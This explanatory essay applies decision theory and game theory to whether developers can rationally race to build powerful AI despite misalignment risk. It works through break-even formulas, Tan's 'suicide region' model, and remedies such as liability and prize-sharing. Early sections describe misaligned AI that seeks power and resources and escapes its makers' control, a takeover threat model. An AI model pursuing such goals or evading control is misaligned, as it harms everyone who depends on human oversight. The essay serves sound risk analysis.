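# Whether It Can Be Rational to Race to Build Powerful AI Despite a Risk of Misalignment

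## The choice between fast and slow development

An AI race is a competition in which companies or states develop artificial intelligence as fast as they can, to build very powerful systems before their rivals do. A developer in a hurry has less time to make its systems safe, and many researchers believe that a powerful enough system, once out of its makers' control, could do irreversible harm to everyone. We can use decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, and game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to examine whether anyone could have good reason to race despite this risk.

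Suppose two developers, A and B, are about equally skilled. To use invented figures, each can take two years to build a system far more capable than any human, with a one-in-five chance of disaster, or take four years and reduce that chance to one in twenty. Suppose also that whichever system is built first determines the outcome for everyone. If A goes slowly and B goes fast, B finishes first, and everyone, including A, faces B's one-in-five risk. If both go fast, the risk is about the same, but A has an even chance of finishing first. Neither knows enough about the other's work to tell whether it is going fast or slowly. A would gladly take four years if it could be sure that B would too.

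### Misaligned systems

The disaster in question comes from a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend and would not accept. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, define the opposite: a system is aligned, roughly, if it acts as its users or designers intend. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is their term for a system at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work.)

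Older writing uses "unfriendly" where people now write "misaligned". The word goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, a long 2001 essay on how to build systems that benefit people and do not harm them. A powerful AI can be unfriendly without being hostile, if it is indifferent to people and has other uses for the things they depend on. The two terms differ when an AI faithfully carries out a dictator's orders, since it is aligned with its designers but hardly friendly to anyone else. An analysis of racing has to count that case as a rival's success, possibly a terrible one, and not as a misalignment disaster.

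Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the usual reasoning for why the disaster would fall on everyone, and not only on the careless developer. Power and resources help with nearly any goal, so a system with the wrong goals may seek both, and it may get them if it is more capable than the people trying to stop it. This reasoning gives no reason to think a careful competitor would be spared. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a strong form of the view in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Argument's review of the book, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, identifies an unstated premise that nobody will soon build a superintelligent system that answers questions honestly and has no long-term goals of its own. The reviewer wanted a much fuller defence of such premises but could not call them fatally flawed.

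The assumption that a disaster would hurt every firm matters a good deal. If a failure hurt mainly the firm that caused it, each firm would have its own reason for caution, and a careful firm could leave reckless rivals to suffer the consequences of their own failures. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) make this assumption in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where they model two competing firms and a disaster permanently ends the profits of both.

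Slow development helps only if safety work needs something that fast development uses up, which could be time or computing power. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each of two firms chooses how fast its own capability grows, while safety advances at a steady rate that neither can change. The danger depends on how far the more capable firm is ahead of safety. A firm that slows down gives safety time to catch up but does no extra safety research. Computing power could matter because the chips that train the next model could instead run safety experiments on the present one. In 2023, OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured on a team for aligning systems smarter than people. It disbanded the team in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite press reports that it had broken the promise.

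There is also a respectable argument against slowing down. Researchers may learn most about aligning powerful systems by studying them, and may one day use them to work on the problem. Slowing capability progress would then slow safety progress too, and four years of slower development might produce little more of it than two years of faster development. How much a delay lowers the risk is an unsettled empirical question.

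### The case for racing, and the usual retort

In conversation, people argue for racing by saying that if we stop, others will build powerful AI anyway, and theirs will be worse. In American debate, the rival is usually China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote two standard texts that make this argument. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that "the single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024): "In the race to AGI, the free world's very survival will be at stake."

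The argument has been well received in Washington. *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. 'go very differently'* (Mollman, 2023) reports that, for Andreessen, these conversations change once somebody mentions China. The day after the presidential inauguration of January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Donald Trump that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Transformer adds, correctly, that the story serves the people who tell it, but that does not make it false. In September 2026, when the heads of several leading AI companies called for a slower pace, Trump refused, saying "Whoever wins AI, wins" (The Straits Times, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*).

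These people face different choices. Trump, according to The Straits Times, also dismissed the companies' concerns as a hoax, and Andreessen's firm a16z introduces his essay with a flat "No" to the idea that AI will kill us all. Someone who puts the risk of disaster near zero has very little to weigh. The difficult position is to grant that the risk is real and still want to race. Aschenbrenner holds this position, since he treats controlling systems much smarter than people as an unsolved technical problem, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that many proponents of racing hold it too.

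Their slogan includes a prediction that the rival will not slow down if we do. Some remarks from China support it. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026), relaying the South China Morning Post, reports that Gao Wen, a member of China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, told a Hong Kong forum in December 2026 that "development is paramount". Distrust is part of the reason. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the Chinese state outlet Global Times, treats the American appeal for restraint as a way of guarding the American lead. However, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. If that is right, an American slowdown would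 slow China too, even if China wanted to keep going.

The slogan also assumes that a rival's success would be far worse than one's own. This assumption usually depends on the winner gaining what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that without such a lead, losing the race is much less bad, because the losers can catch up and the winner cannot dominate all of them together. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Who’ll win AI race?* (2026), the economist Jason Furman doubts that the race has a finish line. He compares the leading AI companies to makers of ever faster cars, whose top speed matters to racing drivers but hardly to anyone else. He makes an exception for cybersecurity and military espionage, where second best may not be enough, and that exception matters a great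 deal if a defence minister is making the decision.

If B will race whatever A does, A faces the risk B creates even if A stops. By racing too, A changes the total risk and improves its own chance of winning if things go well. To decide, A needs to know how much risk it would add and how much worse it would be to lose safely than to win safely. The most common objection to racing is that a race nobody survives has no winner. That is true if disaster occurs, and it is a fair answer to people who talk as though the prize were certain. But like the slogan it answers, it leaves out this comparison, so it doesn't settle what A should do.

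### Expected value, best replies and equilibrium

The tools for choosing between fast and slow development are easier to see in a smaller case. Two growers sell grapes in the same village market. Each can pick now, or wait a week for sweeter fruit and run a one-in-four risk of hail, which would destroy any grapes still on the vine. If both wait, each earns 80 if there is no hail and nothing if there is. The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability, so waiting is worth ¾ × 80 + ¼ × 0 = 60. If the other grower has already picked and sold, the villagers have less left to spend and the sweeter grapes fetch only 40, so the expected value of waiting falls to 30. Picking now carries no risk and earns 70 for a grower who does it alone, or 40 for each if both do.

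| One grower's expected earnings | The other waits | The other picks now |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 60 | 30 |
| Pick now | 70 | 40 |

A best reply is the choice that gives a player the highest expected payoff, given what the other player does. Picking now is the best reply to a grower who waits (70 rather than 60) and to one who picks (40 rather than 30). It is therefore dominant, meaning that it is the best reply whatever the other grower does. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. The only equilibrium here is for both growers to pick now and earn 40 each, although each could have expected 60 if both had waited.

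The game changes if early grapes are sour and a grower who picks alone earns 50 instead of 70. Picking is still the best reply to picking, but waiting is now the best reply to waiting. Neither choice is dominant, there are two equilibria, and each grower has to guess what the neighbour will do. Game theorists call the first version a prisoner's dilemma and the second a coordination game, and much of the disagreement about AI racing is over which one the developers are playing.

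A grower can protect a crop from hail by picking it before the storm, but nothing developer A can choose will protect it from a disaster that developer B causes.

### Rational for whom

"Rational" has more than one meaning in these debates, and people switch between them. In game theory, a choice is normally called rational if it is a best reply to what the player expects the others to do. The growers in the first version are rational in this sense when they pick early. The word can also refer to what is best for the players jointly, and in that sense picking early is a mistake, because a binding agreement to wait would have raised each grower's expected earnings from 40 to 60.

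The interests of everyone who would suffer an AI disaster also matter, and most of those people have no say in either developer's decision. Economists call harm an externality when it falls on others and the player who causes it leaves it out of the calculation. Because of this externality, two companies could cooperate perfectly and still take a risk that the public would refuse. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms count only lost profits, and they note in a footnote that firms would find it easier to hold back together if they counted some of the wider losses.

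Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly distinguish the claim that racing serves a nation's own interest from the claim that a nation morally ought to race because its victory would be much better for the world. They argue against the first claim because it is less demanding, and they think the same objections also defeat the second. Their conclusion that racing is generally in nobody's interest is strong, since it requires the disadvantages to outweigh the benefits even for the likely winner. They also accept that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race.

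### A scale for the outcomes

Comparing these cases requires a common scale. The scale measures how strongly a player prefers one outcome to another and already accounts for the player's attitude to risk, so it does not measure amounts of money.

| Outcome | Payoff to the player |
|---|---|
| The player's own safe success | 1 |
| Nobody ever builds the system | 0 |
| A rival's safe success | 1 − *e* |
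| Disaster | −*L* |

The first two entries are conventions, like the freezing and boiling points of water on a thermometer. The disagreements are about *e* and *L*.

The loss from a rival's win, *e*, which some modelers call enmity, is how much worse the rival's safe success is than one's own. At *e* = 0 the player does not mind who wins. At *e* = 1 a rival's safe success is no better than a world in which nobody ever builds the system, and above 1 it is worse. Andreessen and Aschenbrenner write as though *e* were well above 1. Furman's remarks suggest a small value for most of the economy and a larger one for espionage. *e* would have to reach 1 + *L* for a rival's safe success to be as bad as the disaster itself, which is an irreversible catastrophe.

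The loss from disaster, *L*, is how much worse disaster is than never building, which has a payoff of 0. Suppose a developer is sure to finish first and runs the one-in-five risk from the opening example. Its expected payoff is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × *L*. If *L* = 2, the payoff is 0.4, which is better than never building. If *L* = 10, it is −1.2, which is worse. A company that counts only its own losses might use *L* = 2, while the public might use *L* = 10. They would then disagree about whether to build at all, even though they agree on every probability.

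## Fast or slow when there is no rival

Suppose developer B does not exist and nobody else could build such a system for decades. Developer A still has to choose between fast and slow development. Because no rival could win, *e* drops out of the calculation, and A only has to weigh the risk of disaster against what would be lost by waiting.

### The break-even point

Let *pF* be the residual risk of fast development, meaning the probability of disaster that remains if A takes that course, and let *pS* be the residual risk of slow development. The expected payoff of going fast is the chance of success minus *L* times the chance of disaster:

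(1 − *pF*) × 1 − *pF* × *L* = 1 − *pF*(1 + *L*).

The sum 1 + *L* is the full distance between success and disaster, so it measures the stakes.

Slow development has the same kind of payoff, with *pS* in place of *pF*, but it comes later, and A may value later outcomes less. Let *d* be the share of the value that survives the delay. It is 1 if waiting costs nothing, and it falls if A is impatient or if people who would have benefited die in the meantime. Slow development is then worth

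*d*[1 − *pS*(1 + *L*)].

The factor *d* shrinks the disaster as well as the success, because a slow developer's disaster would also come later.

Suppose fast development carries a 10% risk of disaster, and five more years of work would reduce it to 2%. If *L* = 0, so that disaster is no worse than never building, fast development is worth 0.9 and slow development is worth 0.98*d*. Fast development is then better only if *d* is below about 0.918, which over five years means a discount rate (the yearly percentage by which A marks down later benefits) above about 1.7%. A company that wants a 10% annual return would go fast. If *L* = 9, fast development is worth 1 − 0.1 × 10 = 0 and slow development is worth 0.8*d*, so slow development is better at any *d* above zero.

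| *L* | Fast | Slow | Fast wins if *d* is below | Equivalent yearly discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.98*d* | 0.918 | 1.7% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.96*d* | 0.833 | 3.7% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.90*d* | 0.556 | 12.5% |
| 9 | 0 | 0.80*d* | no value | no rate is high enough |

When *L* is above 9, fast development is worse than never building. When *L* is above 49, slow development is also worse than never building, so A should not build the system.

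The choice between fast and slow depends on how much risk the delay removes, multiplied by the stakes. Knowing whether the risk is small does not settle it. Suppose a developer faces a 40% risk and could cut it only to 39% in five years. At *L* = 0, this developer should go fast at any discount rate above about 0.3%, so it has much less reason to wait than one who could cut the risk from 10% to 2%. Now suppose the risk is 1%, which many people would call small, and five years would reduce it to 0.1%. If *L* = 99, fast development is worth nothing and slow development is worth 0.9*d*, so even a very impatient developer should wait. The level of the risk matters more to whether A should build at all. If waiting can reduce the risk only to 39%, never building is the best choice for any *L* above about 1.6.

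### Lives now and lives later

Both *d* and *L* depend on whose welfare A counts. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that if all goes well, superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would produce medicine that keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching such a system today, with a probability *x* of killing everyone, gives each person (1 − *x*) × 1,400 expected years. That is more than 40 as long as *x* is below about 97%. Bostrom compares the decision to risky heart surgery, where the patient may die on the table but will die of the disease without it.

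The 97% looks less strange on the scale used here. Compared with never building, success gains 1,360 years and disaster loses 40, so *L* is 40/1,360, or about 0.03. Because the loss is so small relative to the gain, building is better than never building at almost any chance of success. But few people want superintelligence never to be built. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares, who propose a ban of unlimited duration, seem to favour building it eventually.

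The choice between now and later is closer, because people die during the wait. If people have 40 years left on average and the death rate is constant, about 2.5% die each year, and *d* is about 0.88 after five years. This is below the break-even value of about 0.92, so A should go fast even though a five-year delay would reduce the risk by eight percentage points. If the same safety work took three years, A should wait for it.

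In general, waiting another year is worth it if doing so reduces the risk by more than 2.5% of the current chance of success. Suppose that launching today carries a 50% risk. If safety work removes 2% of the remaining risk each year, A should launch at once, because the risk falls too slowly to justify the deaths during the delay. If it removes 20% each year, the best delay is seven years. At 50% the best delay is four years, and at 90% it is two. Bostrom's more detailed models show the same pattern, and the best delays are mostly under ten years unless the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow.

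In Bostrom's analysis, the best delay gets longer if people value extra years less the more they already have. A 3% discount rate also lengthens it if success only makes life longer, but a high discount rate can shorten it if success makes life much better. The old and the ill should want an earlier launch than the young and the comfortable, so giving priority to the worse off favours launching sooner. Bostrom also expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have a finished system to study. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then wait some months or a few years before releasing it.

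The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's claim is narrower. He says that his models do not by themselves imply any policy, and he stresses in a note to the online version that a full judgement would have to consider other important factors. The largest factor the models leave out is the interests of people not yet born.

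Bostrom had counted those people in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). As he now summarises that paper, even very long delays can be best from an impersonal standpoint if they lower the risk of existential catastrophe. If a civilisation that gets through safely will last a million years (an invented figure), a five-year delay removes five millionths of its future, so *d* in the formula is 0.999995. At *L* = 0, slow development is then better if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than about five in a million. Other dangers during the wait would raise that threshold. If something else has a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation each year, the delay has to lower the risk by about half a percentage point, which is still far less than eight points.

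In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), Damon Binder was surprised by how easily risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found it worrying that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even higher risks.

### Wealth against survival

Most economic arguments for fast AI are about living standards, which Bostrom's calculation barely depends on. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction higher consumption could justify. In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year it runs. He says he made up the risk figure. Typical American estimates value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times a year's consumption. Another year of AI is therefore worth having, because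 the expected loss is 1% of 6, or 0.06 of a year's consumption, and the gain is 0.10. As people get richer, however, a year of life becomes worth more to them. They should stop running AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

How soon they reach that point depends on their utility function, which describes how well-being rises with consumption. Under logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and the value of a year of life rises slowly. People would run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. If the yearly risk were 2%, they would switch it off at once, because the loss would be 0.12 and the gain still 0.10. Under a more curved utility function, with a coefficient of risk aversion of 2, each doubling adds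 half as much well-being as the last. People would stop after four and a half years, having become 57% richer and accepted a total extinction risk of 4%.

A second model is closer to A's problem. In it, the risk comes all at once, when society adopts the AI, and the alternative is ordinary growth of 2% a year. Launching is better than never building when the risk is below 1/(1 + *L*), so each of Jones's cutoffs implies a value of *L*, as does Bostrom's 97%.

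| What success brings | Attitude to gains | Highest acceptable risk | Implied *L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: 1,400 years of life instead of 40 | Every year counts equally | 97% | 0.03 |
| Jones: 10% growth | Nearly logarithmic | 35% | 1.9 |
| Jones: 10% growth | Risk aversion of 2 | 4.9% | 19 |
| Jones: 10% growth | Risk aversion of 3 | 1.9% | 52 |
| Jones: infinite consumption | Risk aversion of 2 | 7.1% | 13 |
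| Jones: 10% growth and half the death rate | Risk aversion of 2 | 29% | 2.4 |

In the five-year example, when *L* = 1.9, slow development is better unless A's discount rate is above about 6%. When *L* = 19, developing fast is worse than never building, but developing slowly is still worthwhile.

With a risk aversion of 2, even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1%. A year of life today is worth 6 on Jones's scale, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. That gain would justify risking at most a seventh of one's prospects, and the cutoff is half that because ordinary growth would provide part of the gain anyway. Longer life is not limited in this way. Jones describes it as being "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, and halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29%.

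Jones finds the logarithmic results unappealing because they imply that any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) also finds little tolerance for extinction risk when the coefficient of risk aversion is above 1, however fast AI makes the economy grow. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both results come mainly from the shape of the utility function. Jones also points out that his method treats a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would consider extinction much worse and want lower cutoffs.

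If future generations get more weight in this model, the acceptable risk falls towards zero when AI brings wealth but not longer life. When AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, even with a risk aversion of 3, because so many future people would live longer. This result is compatible with "Astronomical Waste" because Jones compares launching with never launching, rather than with launching later. Someone who cares almost as much about the distant future as about the present loses very little by launching five years later, and should still wait if waiting makes success noticeably more likely.

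Jones leaves safety research out of the model, though he accepts that it may be best to delay until the risk is as low as it can get. Tom Houlden added pauses to the model in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (2024). In August 2025 he reported an error in his code. In the corrected version, a pause is best in some cases.

### Whether waiting lowers the risk

All of this assumes that slow development is safer, which depends partly on where the danger comes from. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished the risk of being in a dangerous state, which builds up for as long as the state lasts, from the risk of taking a step into something new. A hiker crossing a slope under loose rocks faces the first kind of risk and should hurry. If the hiker then crosses a river on stepping stones, each stone is a separate risk, and going slowly helps only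 if they use the time to test the next one.

For AI, the state risk comes from having a system of a given capability in use, and the step risk comes from building a more capable one. To add them up, modelers use the hazard rate, which is the rate at which disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard adds up to *H* over the whole period, the probability of disaster is 1 − e^(−*H*).

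Suppose a laboratory passes through three levels of capability, where the hazard from systems in use is 1%, 2% and 4% a month, and learns nothing about safety on the way. If it spends six months at each level, *H* is 0.42 and the probability of disaster is 34%. If it spends a year at each, *H* is 0.84 and the probability is 57%, so going slowly adds 23 percentage points of risk. If the 0.42 came from the three steps up instead of from time spent at each level, *H* would be the same at either speed.

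In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) apply this reasoning to technology in general. If the hazard depends only on how advanced technology is, faster progress shortens the time spent at each dangerous level and cannot raise the total risk. Stopping for good at a dangerous level is the worst choice, because a constant hazard eventually makes disaster certain. They add that richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety. In the latest version of the paper, they conclude that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high.

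Trammell and Aschenbrenner write in their 2024 abstract that acceleration typically raises risk only if policy fails badly enough or if speed itself is dangerous. People who want to slow AI development believe that both conditions hold. Speed itself is dangerous if the hazard of new steps rises more than in proportion to the pace, for instance because running several risky experiments at once is worse than running them in sequence. As for policy, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protection improves over time regardless of how fast technology moves, so faster progress can reduce the chance of long-term survival to zero. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that safety advances at a steady rate puts a developer in much the same position, so the general case for growth does not show that A should hurry.

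Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, puts state risk, step risk and safety research into one model of an AI laboratory. The hazard rate is

[*h* + *k* × speed] × e^(−*S*),

where *h* is the hazard of running the current system, *k* is the hazard of each unit of progress, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Knowledge gained now also protects later systems. A month's pause therefore saves about *m* × *A* − *w*, where *m* is the knowledge gained in that month, *A* is the total hazard still ahead, and *w* is the hazard of standing still with the current system.

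Gan takes the numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, it takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, and the probability of disaster is 75%, far higher than most surveys of AI researchers suggest. At the start, *m* is 0.086, *A* is 1.386 and *w* is 0.002, so a month's pause removes about 0.117 of hazard. Near month 16, a pause begins to add hazard, because the current system is already dangerous and less hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. A year's pause at the start cuts the probability of disaster to 40%, but Gan chose the value of *m* to produce that figure, so it is not evidence that pauses work. If the laboratory also moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety during that year, the probability falls to 15%.

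Gan's case for pausing early seems to conflict with Bostrom's advice to pause late. They disagree about whether a finished system is dangerous before it is released. In Bostrom's model, the risk of an AI disaster comes at launch, so researchers can study the system for a year without adding to that risk. In Gan's model, running the system is dangerous throughout the pause. Gan does find that a later pause can be better if stronger systems make safety research more productive and early knowledge fades. If research becomes three times as productive and half the early knowledge is lost, the best time to start the pause is just after month nine, which leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for an immediate pause.

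The paper's main question is whether a regulator can promise both a ceiling on the monthly hazard, here about 5%, and a delay of no more than a year. Without any safety knowledge, the final system's hazard would be 57 times the ceiling. Bringing it down to the ceiling takes nearly six halvings, and even with all its computing power on safety the laboratory needs 2.9 months for each, or about 17 months in total. The laboratory has 30 months, so the two promises can be compatible only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes. One plan that works at 69% of the assumed productivity spends a year entirely on safety and then follows the original development path a year late. Because the laboratory's computing power has quadrupled by then, it can keep up the original pace with an eighth of that power instead of half, and it puts the rest into safety.

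Under this plan customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, including everything in the first two years. Gan does not express this loss in terms of risk, but we can do so with the break-even formula. The plan leaves a 2% risk if research is as productive as assumed. With that risk, *d* = 0.87 and *L* = 0, slow development is worth about 0.85, compared with 0.25 for full speed.

If safety research produces nothing, however, slowing down raises the probability of disaster. Cutting the share of computing power that goes to capability research from 50% to 7.7% lengthens development from 18 months to 30 and adds 5.4 percentage points. Making the laboratory do its research with models 21 months out of date adds more, 16.8 points, because most of the extra time comes late, when the systems in use are most dangerous.

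A year's pause at the start lowers the probability by 4.7 points, even though nobody learns anything during it, because the laboratory's computing power keeps growing and it then passes through the dangerous levels more quickly. After about month 13, a pause adds risk instead. The benefit of the early pause depends on the step hazard rising only in proportion to speed. If sudden jumps are especially dangerous, catching up after the pause could add more risk than the pause removed. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could backfire, and he adds that pausing too early could make people less willing to accept a pause later, when it would help.

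When waiting adds risk, *pS* is higher than *pF*. Slow development is then worse than fast development however patient A is, unless the risk is so high that A should not build at all. In Gan's scenario, cutting the capability share raises the risk if safety research is useless and lowers it if the research is as productive as assumed. Nobody has measured how productive real safety research is in these terms.

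## The choice when the rival will race regardless

Now suppose that developer B is back and will race whatever A does. A can only decide whether to join a race that B has already started.

### When racing is the best reply

Let *r* be the total probability of disaster, whichever developer causes it, and let *w* be A's chance of winning if there is no disaster. Both depend on A's choice. Assume for now that disaster is equally likely whoever wins. Without a disaster, A gets 1 if it wins and 1 − *e* if B wins, which averages 1 − *e*(1 − *w*). With a disaster, A gets −*L*. Its expected payoff is therefore

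(1 − *r*)[1 − *e*(1 − *w*)] − *rL*.

Write *rF* and *wF* for the values if A goes fast, and *rS* and *wS* for the values if it goes slowly. Subtracting the slow payoff from the fast one and rearranging shows that racing is better when

(1 − *rF*) × *e* × (*wF* − *wS*) > (*rF* − *rS*) × [*L* + 1 − *e*(1 − *wS*)].

The left side is the value of a better chance of winning, which counts only if there is no disaster. On the right, *rF* − *rS* is the added risk, and the bracketed term is the difference in value between a disaster and the safe outcome A could expect if it went slowly.

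Suppose *e* = 0.8, and racing raises A's chance of winning from 0.2 to 0.5 and the total risk from 10% to 15%.

| Outcome | A goes slowly | A races |
|---|---|---|
| A wins safely | 18% | 42.5% |
| B wins safely | 72% | 42.5% |
| Disaster | 10% | 15% |

The left side is 0.85 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.204, and the right side is 0.05 × (*L* + 0.36), so racing is better when *L* is below about 3.7.

The table gives the same answer more quickly. Racing lowers the chance that B wins safely by 29.5 percentage points and raises the chance of disaster by 5 points. Compared with A's own success, B's safe success is worse for A by *e* and a disaster is worse by 1 + *L*. A should therefore race if a disaster would be less than 5.9 times (29.5/5) as bad as B's safe success.

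Racing can be A's best reply and still be bad for the two developers together. It lowers B's chance of winning by as much as it raises A's. If both have the same *e* and *L*, these changes cancel in the joint total, leaving only the added risk. A's racing then makes the pair worse off unless each thinks the other's victory far worse than a disaster. People outside the race who do not care who wins also get only the added risk from A's racing. Those who do care, perhaps because they would have to live under the winner, have their own *e*.

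### Tan's model, in which the disaster cancels

If A's racing adds no risk, the right side of the condition is zero and *L* drops out, so A should race however terrible the disaster would be, as long as it cares at all who wins. This is roughly the case in the opening example, where everyone faces a one-in-five risk whether B races alone or both race.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a model of two states on this case. Either state can deploy AGI at a cost *I*. With probability π the system is aligned and worth *V*, of which the first state to deploy (the leader) keeps all but a share *s* that goes to the follower. If the system is misaligned, both states lose *D*. The expected payoffs are

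leader: (1 − *s*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: *s*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

Tan lets *V* vary randomly in continuous time, as share prices do in financial models, and lets π rise with the time spent on safety research. The main results don't depend on the random path. They come from comparing the payoffs from leading and following at the moment of deployment. Both payoffs contain (1 − π)*D*, so it cancels, and leading is better than following once *V* is above *I*/[(1 − 2*s*)π], a threshold that doesn't include *D*.

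For example, take the invented values *I* = 10, π = 0.8, *D* = 100 and *s* = 0. Leading is better than following when *V* is above 12.5, but it has a positive expected payoff only when *V* is above 37.5, because the leader's expected gain must exceed its investment plus its expected loss from disaster, which is 20. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region". At *V* = 20, the leader's expected payoff is −14 and the follower's is −20, so each state would rather lead than let the other lead, even though leading has a negative expected payoff.

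If *D* rises to 1,000, the upper threshold rises to 262.5 while the lower one stays at 12.5. This is what Tan means by saying that the suicide region widens as the disaster gets worse. It does not mean that a worse disaster makes anyone deploy sooner. The states deploy at the same point as before, and more of those deployments have a negative expected value. (Tan's draft of May 2026 misprints the condition for the region to exist and has a sign error in the proof that it widens. Neither affects the result: if the winner takes everything, the region exists for any *D* above zero.)

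Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that holds its fire can expect to survive. There, the more destructive a war would be, the more reluctant both sides are to strike first. In the AI model, holding back protects nobody, so Tan doubts that a "warning shot" (a serious but survivable AI accident) would slow the race merely by convincing people that a full disaster would be worse than they had thought.

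### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan offers two ways to close the suicide region. One is a penalty that falls only on the state or company that deploys a misaligned system. The follower does not pay this penalty, so it does not cancel out. In the numerical example, a penalty of 100, equal to *D*, raises the deployment threshold from 12.5 to 37.5, enough to stop the leader from deploying when it expects to lose by doing so. A penalty of 200 raises the threshold to 62.5, the point at which the two states' combined expected payoff turns positive. Tan's rule that liability should equal 2*D* is meant to reach this higher threshold. The rule is based only on the two racers' losses, so a planner who also counted everyone else's would need a larger penalty.

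Nobody can collect a penalty after an existential disaster, so Tan would make the developer deposit the money beforehand and forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. Because this forfeit is certain, it can be much smaller than the penalty in the formula, which the leader pays only if the system is misaligned. In the example, losing 40 for sure has the same effect as a 20% chance of losing 200. But 20% of twice the cost of a global catastrophe is still more than any company could deposit, and Tan accepts that liability is better suited to severe but survivable accidents.

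A large penalty may also fail to deter a developer that cares enough about winning. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) recommends assuming that AI companies believe the winner of the race to AGI will effectively decide humanity's fate. A company that believes this might be willing to forfeit its deposit to win, and Tan concedes that his leader might do the same.

The other remedy is to share the prize, which lowers *e*. Tan suggests a treaty version of a windfall clause, a promise to hand over part of any enormous profits from AI. In the example, giving the follower 40% of the prize raises the threshold to 62.5. At 50%, leading brings no advantage, so neither state would incur *I* to get there first. Sharing works well if the loser mainly fears missing out on wealth. But if the winner gains complete dominance, as Tan assumes, the loser could not force the winner to share.

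### What happens when the second racer adds risk

The disaster term *D* cancels in Tan's model because A's choice cannot affect the probability of disaster. Only one system is deployed, both states have the same π, and Tan compares leading now with letting the rival lead now. If A's restraint delayed deployment by even a few months, and useful safety research was done in that time, π would differ between the two payoffs and *D* would no longer cancel. Tan defends his assumption by pointing out that the race he models is already under way, whereas the players in a RAND study can still choose restraint.

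A second racer is likely to add some risk, for several reasons. If both developers build dangerous systems, either system could cause the disaster. If A races, B may also have less time to study each of its models before building the next. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that much safety research consists of testing whether a model is dangerous, which helps only if the developer can stop when it finds danger. A developer committed to racing benefits less from such tests.

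Even a small added risk changes the conclusion. The next table shows the highest *L* at which A should still race, using the example's other figures (a 10% risk if A goes slowly, and a chance of winning that rises from 0.2 to 0.5).

| Added risk | *e* = 0.2 | *e* = 0.8 | *e* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | any *L* | any *L* | any *L* |
| 1 point | 4.5 | 21 | 54 |
| 5 points | 0.2 | 3.7 | 10.8 |
| 10 points | never race | 1.6 | 5.4 |
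| 20 points | never race | 0.5 | 2.7 |

Part of Tan's result still holds. With *e* = 0.8 and one point of added risk, A's expected payoff from racing is negative once *L* is above about 4.9, yet racing remains its best reply until *L* reaches 21. In this range, it is rational for A to race even though A would prefer that nobody ever built the system. With five points of added risk, the range shrinks to values of *L* between 3.4 and 3.7. The claim that the size of the disaster cannot deter anyone no longer holds, because an *L* above the upper limit deters A.

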